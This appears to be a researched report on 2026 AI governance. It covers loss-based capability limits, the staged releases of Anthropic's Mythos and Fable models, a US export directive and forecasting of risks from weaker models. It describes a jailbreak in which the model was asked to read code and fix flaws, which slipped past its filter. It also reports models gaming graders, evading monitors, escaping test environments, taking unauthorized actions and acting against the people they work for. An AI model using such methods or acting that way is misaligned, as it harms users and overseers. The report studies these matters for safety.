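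There is older evidence that loss tracks ability. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng et al., 2024) compared models of different sizes trained on different amounts of data. Models with the same loss performed about equally well on other tasks, whatever their size. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain point, and then began to improve. That is close to what Pachocki describes, but the models in the study shared the same kind of data, tokenizer and design, while models from rival companies differ in all three.

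Pachocki acknowledges several limitations of using loss to measure capability. Loss does not show what a model can do, so it is useful as a warning only if new abilities keep appearing as loss falls. He doesn't know which abilities will appear between 0.68 and 0.70, and thinks it possible that nobody is testing for them today. Long written reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their loss. Each company also measures loss on its own data, so OpenAI's 0.76 cannot be compared with a figure from Anthropic or Google.

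No one knows how low loss can go, so it is hard to tell how large an advance a given drop represents. Some text is impossible to predict, so the floor must be above zero. For OpenAI's code, going from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the remaining avoidable error if the floor were 0.60, but only about a sixth if it were 0.30.

Don't Worry About the Vase notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that it is unclear whether the published figures correct for this. The set of unseen code is also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact, though the blog doubts this. A more serious problem is that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss, although they came out almost three years apart and GPT-5.2 is much more capable. For most of that period, OpenAI's progress came from the training that loss does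 not measure, and loss began to fall quickly again only in 2026.

### Proposals for common limits

Pachocki published the figures to support a proposal that developers agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to train models beyond them. Each limit would stay in place until researchers reached a named milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, and developers would then move to the next limit. One such milestone would be a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or software read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Developers would also agree on common tests and check one another's safety claims.

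A loss limit could stop a developer before it knew what the model's dangers were, whereas a threshold for biological weapons in the safety policies applies once a model has been tested for that danger. Developers can also measure loss during pretraining, before they have added the skills that most evaluations test. When OpenAI began using its model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions to long-open mathematics problems appeared one after another in a single internal chat thread. Pachocki wants an early limit because he thinks something similar could happen in AI research as early as 2027, and he doubts that work on alignment and monitoring would keep up.

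Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, points out that Pachocki did not propose a figure for the first limit or a date for it to begin. Without a figure, we can't judge how much the proposal would restrain anyone. With OpenAI already at 0.76, a limit of 0.70 would allow considerable further progress, while a limit of 0.75 would allow very little.

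Eight days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, set out two broader principles in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*: limits on how far superintelligent AI may exceed human ability should evolve over time, and developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each successive capability threshold. Altman added that the limits could rise as people gained confidence in safety measures and as human abilities grew (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman want AI companies to agree on these limits together.

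Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the article, dismissed it as "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is too harsh on the second principle, because a rule that a developer may not proceed until it has shown adequate safeguards can hold a model back indefinitely, even if the limit is meant to rise eventually. Whether it does depends on who decides that the safeguards are adequate. If each company decides for itself, Downes is more or less right, because a company can raise its limit whenever it feels confident.

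### Kaplan's reply

On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with the company's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) praised Pachocki for publishing data that companies rarely share and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. He thought loss had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

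The clearest is that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's losses with Anthropic's capability index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index (AECI) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1, both from 2024, had the same loss, but o1 scored 15.5 points higher. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason at length before answering. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower, so a limit that barred models with a loss below 0.89 would have ruled out GPT-4.5 and allowed o3.

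Kaplan also objects that companies could manipulate the number. Choices about how to set up training or format the test can change the loss without a matching change in the finished model's abilities. For example, a company close to a limit on code prediction might leave some code out of pretraining and teach the model programming later. Companies wouldn't need to cheat, because each measures loss on its own code and could reasonably defend its choices. Kaplan thinks outsiders can compare how steeply the companies' loss curves fall, but not the loss levels.

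The last objection is that if companies agree to limit pretraining but not reinforcement learning, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. This is plausible because reinforcement learning rewards results, so a model can learn to fool whatever is grading it instead of doing the task properly. A limit meant to buy time for safety research could then lead to models that are harder to trust.

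These are strong objections to a limit based on loss alone, but Pachocki wanted "other measurements" as well and had already conceded that loss does not reflect gains from reasoning. If one of those measurements captured the effect of reinforcement learning, companies would gain little by shifting to reinforcement learning. The two men mainly disagree about how prominent loss should be, and Kaplan's table is good evidence that it should not be the main measurement.

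Critics had complained that Anthropic preferred capability evaluations but had not named a concrete alternative to loss. Kaplan then suggested tracking a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also offered to share data with OpenAI and other developers. Monitoring evasion and research speed-up reflect the danger more directly than loss does. A model that can evade its monitors undermines the milestone that Pachocki would require before raising a limit, and a large speed-up in research would cross Anthropic's threshold.

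They are also harder to check from outside. The capability index has the same problems as the benchmarks in it, and only the company can see how much of its research AI is doing. Anthropic has begun to publish some of this information in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers the share of research that AI performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents and how it divides up its computing power. The company plans to have independent evaluators from several organisations monitor these figures, with access to internal systems and data comparable to that of its own risk assessors.

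## How were the strongest models of 2026 released?

Developers wrote their first capability thresholds for models that did not yet exist. By April 2026, Anthropic had a model that it considered too good at hacking to offer to the public. Over the next eight months, Anthropic and OpenAI tried several ways of releasing such models. At first, Anthropic alone chose who got access. The US government became involved in June, and one of its orders led Anthropic to take its best public model offline for almost three weeks.

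Prices in the table are for a million tokens of input and a million tokens of output.

| Date (2026) | Model | Who had access | Main terms | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | 11 outside launch partners and over 40 other organisations, later about 150 more | Defensive security work; $25/$125 | Anthropic |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | The public | A weaker model answers risky requests; $10/$50 | Anthropic |
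| 9 June | Claude Mythos 5 | A small group of Mythos Preview's users | Same model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted; $10/$50 | Anthropic, working with the US government |
| 12 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No customers | Ban on use by foreign nationals | US government; Anthropic cut off everyone in order to comply |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 | Some US organisations | Access restored | US government |
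| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Sol | About 20 partners | Temporary preview | OpenAI, at the government's request |
| 1 July | Fable 5 | The public | Access restored, with a new filter | Anthropic, after the government lifted its controls |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | The public (Fable); a small set of vetted organisations (Mythos) | Same model, different safeguards | Anthropic |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | The public (Fable); vetted security teams and life scientists (Mythos) | Same model, different safeguards; $8/$40 for Mythos | Anthropic |

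### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April but did not release it to the public because it thought the model was too good at finding flaws in software. According to *Project Glasswing*, this skill came directly from the model's general coding ability. A model that can understand and change a complex program can also find its weak points, so the company could not easily sell one skill without the other. In *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic gives another reason for restricting such models, which is that people might use them to create dangerous biological weapons.

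Mythos Preview had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers. Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to give the people who maintain important software a head start in fixing them. The outside launch partners were the technology companies Google, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services, the hardware makers NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model, and Anthropic later added about 150 more in over 15 countries.

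The partners used the model for defensive security work, and Anthropic promised to share what it learned with the rest of the industry. The list price was high, but Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits, enough for 800 billion output tokens. It also pledged to donate $4 million to open-source security organisations.

Mythos may have been used for offense as well as defense. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* relays a Financial Times report that the US National Security Agency was using the model to carry out cyberattacks.

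### One model in two forms

On 9 June Anthropic released one new model under two names. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards. It gave Claude Mythos 5, which had the safeguards lifted in some areas, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers in Glasswing as an upgrade to Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes Fable 5 as more capable than any model the company had made generally available before.

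Anthropic released its first Mythos model to the public only two months after judging a model of this class unsafe for public release. In Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026), Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, attributes the timing to the company's greater confidence in its guardrails. In the month before launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on the guardrails.

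With Fable 5, everyone gets the stronger model C minus some of its abilities, whereas in a simpler staged release the public gets model B while selected organisations try C. Most people lose little, because most work doesn't involve hacking or biology. But the boundary between general release and limited access now depends on software recognising dangerous requests. To misuse Mythos Preview, an outsider first had to get into Glasswing or steal someone's access, while an outsider with a Fable 5 account only has to get past the filter.

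### What happens to a risky request

The filter consists of classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers during a conversation. If a programmer asks Fable 5 to explain an error message, the classifiers flag nothing and the model answers. If the programmer then asks it to search a program for security holes, the classifiers block the request because an attacker might ask for the same thing, even though the programmer is probably honest. They also block plainly harmful requests, such as one for a chain of exploits for breaking into a system.

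When the classifiers block something, the user sees a notice, and Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answers instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company also blocks some requests it knows are likely to be harmless, as a safety margin, so that a person who gets just past the classifiers will usually get something harmless. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch and accepted that this would frustrate honest users.

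Anthropic backs up the classifiers with refusal training and monitoring for misuse. It keeps customers' data for 30 days for this monitoring, a policy that it says has hurt its relations with customers.

These measures do not make the model impossible to jailbreak, or trick into giving answers that the safeguards should block. Anthropic distinguishes jailbreaks that reach only into the safety margin, those that unlock one harmful behaviour, and universal jailbreaks, which unlock a wide range of them. Before launch, Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards. They found no universal jailbreak, but Anthropic expected that someone eventually would.

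Anthropic also limited Fable 5's help with building frontier language models. The company said it was worried about AI development accelerating, while critics suspected it of trying to avoid helping competitors. Anthropic first planned to hide these limits, so users would not have known that a weaker model had answered them. It changed its mind after a backlash, according to the Center for AI Safety. Hidden limits would have been a particular problem for outside researchers, who could have mistaken Opus 4.8's weaknesses for Fable 5's.

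### A voluntary order

On 2 June, a week before Fable 5 came out, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and security. In the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), he rejects "overly burdensome regulation" of the industry. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the administration had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, when it seemed ready to sign.

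President Trump's executive order gave federal agencies until 1 August to design a voluntary framework for frontier developers to work with the government before releasing a model, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). The order expressly creates no power to require a licence or advance clearance for a model, as another law firm, Alston & Bird, points out in *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*.

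Developers who took part would give the government up to 30 days with a new model. The rejected draft had allowed 90 days, and some people in the industry had wanted 14. The Center for AI Safety describes this period as coming before general release, while BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's comparison of the two versions, places it before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners. If BGR's more detailed reading is right, a cautious developer would release a model in three stages, first to the government, then to partners, and then to the public.

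### The June directive

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, reports that the directive came from the Commerce Department.

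Anthropic could not reliably check customers' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), published about five hours after the letter arrived, calls the controls the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced models. The government issued the controls before the agencies had designed the voluntary framework.

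The letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. Anthropic soon learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the method as essentially asking the model to read a particular program and fix any flaws. This got around a filter meant to stop people from asking for the flaws directly. Fable 5 identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

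Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and also found no risk beyond what other public models already posed. He said that if the administration wanted to beat China, the restriction was "about the dumbest thing they could possibly do", according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026).

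The Center for AI Safety presents the case for the government. Anthropic itself had decided that the version without these safeguards was too risky for the public. If people can easily jailbreak Fable 5, they have something close to Mythos 5, and a government would intervene if any other technology posed a comparable danger.

The reasoning is sound, but the Amazon method unlocked work that much weaker models would do without any trick, not Mythos-level hacking. On Friday evening officials may not have known how much the method could unlock, and a short suspension while they found out would have been easier to defend than an order with no stated grounds or end date.

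Anthropic wanted governments to have the power to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. It objected to recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over one narrow jailbreak, and thought that applying this standard to all developers would halt nearly all new frontier releases.

The episode is strong evidence for one part of the case for staging. Anthropic could withdraw a model worldwide within hours because it had kept the weights. However, officials had asked for a restriction on only some users, and Anthropic could enforce it only by cutting off all of them.

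### How Fable 5 came back

Anthropic and the government spent the next two weeks reviewing the report. On 26 June officials let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. This version had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but Anthropic knew who those users were. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned for users worldwide the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon method in more than 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined both the new safeguards and the old ones that had worried the government. According to Anthropic, they agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

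The return came with conditions. In a letter quoted by 9to5Mac, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed an export licence because it had agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for future releases. Anthropic publicly promised to give government testers early access to any model that materially advanced the frontier in areas relevant to national security. It also promised them the safeguards to test, staff to work alongside them and computing power for joint research.

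These commitments resemble what the executive order had asked companies to do voluntarily. Some continued nearly two years of cooperation, but Anthropic made the new commitments after its two best models had been offline for more than two weeks. Other developers could reasonably conclude that declining a voluntary review might hurt their business.

Anthropic also proposed a common way to judge jailbreaks, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score each jailbreak on four points: how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. The Amazon method would score low on the first, since weaker models could do the same work. An agreed scale would have given both sides a more definite basis for their argument in June, but it would still leave open how high a score justifies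 withdrawing a model from all users.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the approved customers

OpenAI followed on 26 June, when it announced its most powerful model, GPT-5.6 Sol. At the administration's request, it limited the model to a small group of partners. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* (Constantin, 2026) reports that there were about 20 partners and that the government approved each one individually. Sam Altman had discussed the release with Lutnick two days before the announcement.

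*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that officials had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. OpenAI complied, but said publicly that government control over who gets access should not become "the long-term default". It called the preview a temporary step towards wider availability "in the coming weeks", though the statement gave no exact date.

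The company objected to officials controlling the customer list, but not to releasing the model in stages. It said that Sol was better at helping people find and fix flaws than at carrying out attacks, and that the model did not cross the company's risk threshold. However, it acknowledged that Sol might pose unforeseen risks, especially in combination with other tools, and cited this uncertainty as a reason for a phased release with stronger safeguards.

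There are good arguments for and against that complaint. A company has a commercial interest in a short preview, and intelligence agencies may know about threats that the company does not. But officials can favour some firms over others, and outsiders could not check for this because OpenAI did not name any of the approved customers. Anthropic had named its launch partners for Mythos Preview.

David Sacks, an investor who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, blamed the scrutiny partly on Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who he said had come to Washington in April and alarmed everyone about a "cyber weapon called Mythos". Sacks conceded that there was "some truth" to the warning. When a developer explains why it is withholding a model, it also gives the government a reason to look closely at its next one.

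### From restricted models to restricted settings

In August, OpenAI paused some of its work as its Astra model approached the Critical threshold. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasts this with Anthropic, which had insisted days earlier that its safety measures were good enough to continue. That contrast had ended by 1 September, when Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Teams could return to their old jobs only after meeting set security criteria.

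On the same day, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, again one model with two levels of safeguards. The public got Fable, and Mythos remained with a small set of vetted organisations. In *Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are here*, Birchler (2026) welcomed the release as the first official confirmation of how the two lines were related, although Anthropic had already explained this in June.

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November and opened Mythos, the restricted version, to applications from security teams and life scientists. Security teams apply through a Cyber Verification Program, and life scientists through a similar program. Mythos users generally have to accept 30 days of data storage for safety monitoring. Anthropic plans to let businesses keep the data on their own systems while its automated monitoring runs there. Mythos 5.2 costs about a third as much as Mythos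 Preview did in April, so price is less of a barrier.

The verification programmes also cover Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, which are not Mythos models. Anthropic's test results suggest why:

| Test | Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5.5 without safeguards | Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack scenarios (CyScenarioBench) | 61.7% | 67.6% | 76.3% |
| Rediscovering known software flaws | 78.3% | 81.3% | 89.6% |
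| Designing proteins that bind to a target | 79.1% | 82.6% | 85.1% |

Without its safeguards, Opus 5.5 scored higher on all three tests than Mythos 5.1, September's restricted model. Within a few months, abilities that Anthropic had reserved for vetted users had reached its ordinary models. The company responded by restricting what each model would do depending on who was using it. For most purposes, these restrictions take little away from the public. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% with its safeguards on, compared with 75.3% for Mythos 5.2.

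One of the older ideas behind staging no longer applies very well. In 2019 OpenAI could keep a dangerous ability from the public by withholding its largest model. Anthropic now sells several models with dangerous abilities, and each new one needs working classifiers.

### The pause of November 2026

By the end of November Anthropic had decided that its classifiers were not good enough. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argued that companies had to "slow down enough" to get through a dangerous period safely, though he still thought that stopping AI development was neither feasible nor desirable. He announced several measures, which some news reports ran together:

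- **General release.** Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the classifiers that detect misuse. This had pushed back some launches.
- **Internal use.** It had delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.
- **Research.** As an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier before using that model for research on making future models more capable.
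- **Training.** It had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

The six-week delay applies to a model that Anthropic has not yet begun to pretrain, although Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes it as a delay to a model's public release. The pause on general release has no fixed length. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, points out that models already on sale are unaffected.

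The six weeks are meant to give Anthropic time to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people intend). Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company may extend the delay if it is dissatisfied with its progress in January, and that its shares rose on the news. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

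In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the six-week training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company loses much less than six weeks of progress.

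Amodei and Lifland can both be right, because Amodei is measuring what a company in a close race loses, and Lifland is measuring the time that everyone else gains. Anthropic mainly wanted to make the next model safer and harder to steal, and the forecast does not measure whether it succeeds. If the main purpose were to postpone dangerous capabilities, two or three days would achieve little. Outsiders will also find it hard to judge whether the next model is safer and harder to steal, because Anthropic will resume when it is satisfied with its own progress.

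The 14-day wait applies staging before any release, giving staff time to test a new model before it helps build its successor. Restricting public access does nothing to slow that process, because a developer can use an unreleased model to build a stronger one. Amodei proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, much longer than Anthropic's own.

Lifland gives these median estimates of how far such waits would push back two milestones:

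| Wait after each new model | AI does all AI research | AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months later | About 3.5–5 months later |

The later milestone is delayed by more than one waiting period because each generation of models has to wait again. The estimates for the longer wait are based on the generous assumption that it would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, separately used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They say the effect is modest because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

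Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found Anthropic's offer of a 14-day wait so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. Lifland would prefer a full pause in AI research and development, but considers the short wait "non-negligible" and useful practice for a longer one. Lifland's view seems fairer. Anthropic has called the wait an experiment, and two weeks may be enough to catch an obvious problem in a new model, though it leaves little time to correct one.

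### Google, Meta and xAI

Anthropic and OpenAI made the releases to selected partners described here. Google joined Glasswing at launch, sold other members access to Mythos Preview through its cloud service, and helped draft the scale for judging jailbreaks. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI were not among Glasswing's launch partners.

Google also had a strong model. In Anthropic's November comparison, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9% on a test of business tasks, ahead of Fable 5.2's 51.4%, but 41.1% on a coding test, behind Fable's 49.1%. The comparison includes no cybersecurity score for Gemini, so it doesn't show whether Google faced the same problem as Anthropic. Both companies did have trouble controlling models in testing. Johnson reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta escaped internal test environments over the summer.

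None of the June restrictions legally applied to Google, Meta or xAI. The directive covered two Anthropic models, and the executive order let each company decide whether to participate. Anthropic has asked for binding rules that apply equally to all frontier developers, which would also keep it from bearing the burden alone.

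## Do weaker models reveal the risks of stronger ones?

Staged release assumes that experience with one model helps a developer release the next one more safely. That depends on how much the two models have in common. Researchers can forecast a stronger model's average performance fairly well from weaker models. They are much worse at forecasting particular abilities, and a stronger model can behave better or worse than its predecessor. Wider use reveals many problems that testing misses, but these are mainly problems with the model already in use.

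### Forecasting average performance

Developers can't afford to try every idea on a full-size model, so they train small ones and extrapolate. They usually use a scaling law, an equation for how pretraining loss (how badly a model predicts unseen text) falls as the model and its training data grow. The standard form, which Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, also use, is

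loss = E + A / pᵃ + B / dᵇ

Here p is the number of parameters and d the amount of training data. E is the loss that would remain however large both became, and researchers estimate all the constants by training small models. If a developer divides its computing power optimally between size and data, the avoidable part of the loss (everything above E) shrinks by the same proportion each time computing power grows tenfold. For example, if that proportion is a fifth, three small models, each with ten times the computing power of the one before, might have avoidable losses of 1.00, 0.80 and 0.64. The predicted avoidable loss for a model with ten times the computing power of the third would then be 0.51.

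Lourie and colleagues estimated such a law from models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on one with 268 million. It worked only after a thorough search for the best training settings. When they tried 4 combinations of settings per model size, they could see no law. With 64 they got an imprecise one, and with 256 an accurate one. They warn that small errors compound when researchers extrapolate a loss. Their largest model was less than a fifth the size of GPT-2.

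*Signal and Noise* (2025), a study of language model evaluation, describes and uses the usual method for forecasting a test score, which is to predict a large model's loss on the task and then convert that loss into a score. Both steps can go wrong. Averaging over many tasks helps because some of the errors cancel, and *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) cites several studies in which averages were more predictable than many of the individual scores. But a developer deciding on safeguards needs to know about one ability, such as hacking, and a good forecast of the average may be of little use for predicting it.

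### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic pointed out that loss fell smoothly as models grew, but some abilities appeared abruptly. Small versions of GPT-3 could hardly add three-digit numbers, while the largest usually could. Researchers began to call such abilities emergent.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer and a model gets credit only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right half the time will get the whole answer right about 0.1% of the time. At 80% per digit it scores about 11%, and at 95% about 60%. The model's accuracy per digit improves steadily, but its score stays near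 zero and then rises sharply.

The scoring method explains some of the sudden jumps in measured performance, but *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) points to others that remain under different scoring. The score that jumps may also be the one that matters for safety, since an attacker gains little from a nearly finished exploit. Developers would benefit from tracking partial success as an early warning, but the harm may still arrive suddenly.

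Lourie, Hu and Cho also re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see how common irregular progress is. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39%). On the rest, scores jumped, fell, went up and down, or showed no clear trend. The pattern sometimes depended on the experiment. Scores on one set of common-sense questions rose and fell in one study but improved steadily in another. Lourie, Hu and Cho acknowledge that better methods may make forecasts more reliable.

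### How accurate are recent forecasts?

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tested six forecasting methods on 38 models, fitting each method to older models and checking its predictions against newer ones. The best method used a model's release date to estimate its general ability, then used that estimate to predict its score on a particular benchmark. Its typical error on the strongest models was about 8 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for predicting the score directly from the date.

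They then used a similar method, with a typical error of 9.5 points, to forecast the best scores of January 2026. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, they predicted 55% for a model with simple tools and 66% for one with the best tools. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software problems, the forecasts were much further apart, at 54% and 87%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model of the time, solved 33% of those problems with the researchers' own simple tools and 62% with the best public ones. Even a perfect forecast of the next model could therefore mislead a developer if users later found better ways to run it.

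The researchers warned that the method might be too cautious because it also ignored gains from letting models reason for longer. OpenAI's models scored 49 points higher on capture-the-flag exercises after three months of 2025, so a forecast of one dangerous ability can be off by much more than 8 points.

Forecasts are easier within a single training run. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) predicts a model's final scores from its state about an eighteenth of the way through training. Predictions from loss were off by an average of 5.9 percentage points across ten tasks, and task-specific measures reduced the average error to 2.4 points. Errors varied widely between tasks. Predictions from loss alone were off by 0.1 points on a set of easy science questions but by 13.1 on the harder set from the same benchmark. A developer could use such forecasts to prepare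 safeguards before training ends, without waiting for the public to try a model.

### Does bad behaviour carry over?

A model may behave better or worse as it becomes more capable. *AM-Bench* (2026) places AI agents in situations where they might act against the interests of the people they work for. OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 nano did so in 18.5% of cases, the medium-sized GPT-5.4 mini in 14.3% and the full GPT-5.4 in 12.5%. Anyone who judged the full model by the smaller ones would have overestimated how often it acts this way.

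*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compares a small and a large model from each of two families on the same 80 cases:

| Family | Small model safe, large model unsafe | Small model unsafe, large model safe |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | 10 | 4 |
| Qwen3.6 | 1 | 13 |

In each family, the two models had the same outcome in 66 cases, so the small model's result usually predicted the large one's. In the remaining cases, the large model was mostly the one that failed in the gpt-oss family, while the small model was mostly the one that failed in the other. A developer that had tested only the small gpt-oss model would have had no warning of ten failures in the large one. One explanation is that a more capable model can find ways to game a target that a weaker one would miss.

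In *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), Chen, Lee and colleagues tried to predict such failures directly. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets, some of which contained bad advice or other subtle flaws, and measured whether each model became more prone to 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as flattery or cheating on a target. They built a forecasting system from the results of the 12 weaker models, then tested it on the 5 strongest, using datasets the system had not seen.

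The system was right 69.7% of the time on a test set in which half the cases were failures, so guessing would score 50%. Its main evidence came from an AI that read the training data for signs of trouble. This worked better than asking leading AI models for a forecast, even when they were shown how weaker models had turned out after training on the same data. The result is encouraging because developers can inspect training data before they build the stronger model, but it gives less support to the idea that a weaker model's record is enough. The experiment was also limited. It measured behaviour with multiple-choice questions and used only 1,000 training examples per dataset, and its strongest models, such as GPT-4.1, were well below the frontier.

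### What wider use reveals

Releasing a model to more people reveals rare failures simply because they make more requests. If a failure has probability p on each request, and requests are independent, the chance of at least one failure in n requests is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a behaviour that occurs once in a million requests:

| Requests | Chance of at least one case | Expected number of cases |
|---|---|---|
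| 10,000 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 1 million | 63% | 1 |
| 3 million | 95% | 3 |
| 1 billion | almost 100% | 1,000 |

A developer that runs 10,000 tests will almost certainly miss this behaviour. If it gives access to 50 organisations that each make 2,000 requests a day, the model will receive 3 million requests in a month, and the developer will very probably encounter at least one case. General release could then produce a thousand cases.

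A model can pass every test and still fail many times once it is widely used. If 10,000 tests produce no failures, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as one in 3,300, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a billion requests would produce about 300,000 failures.

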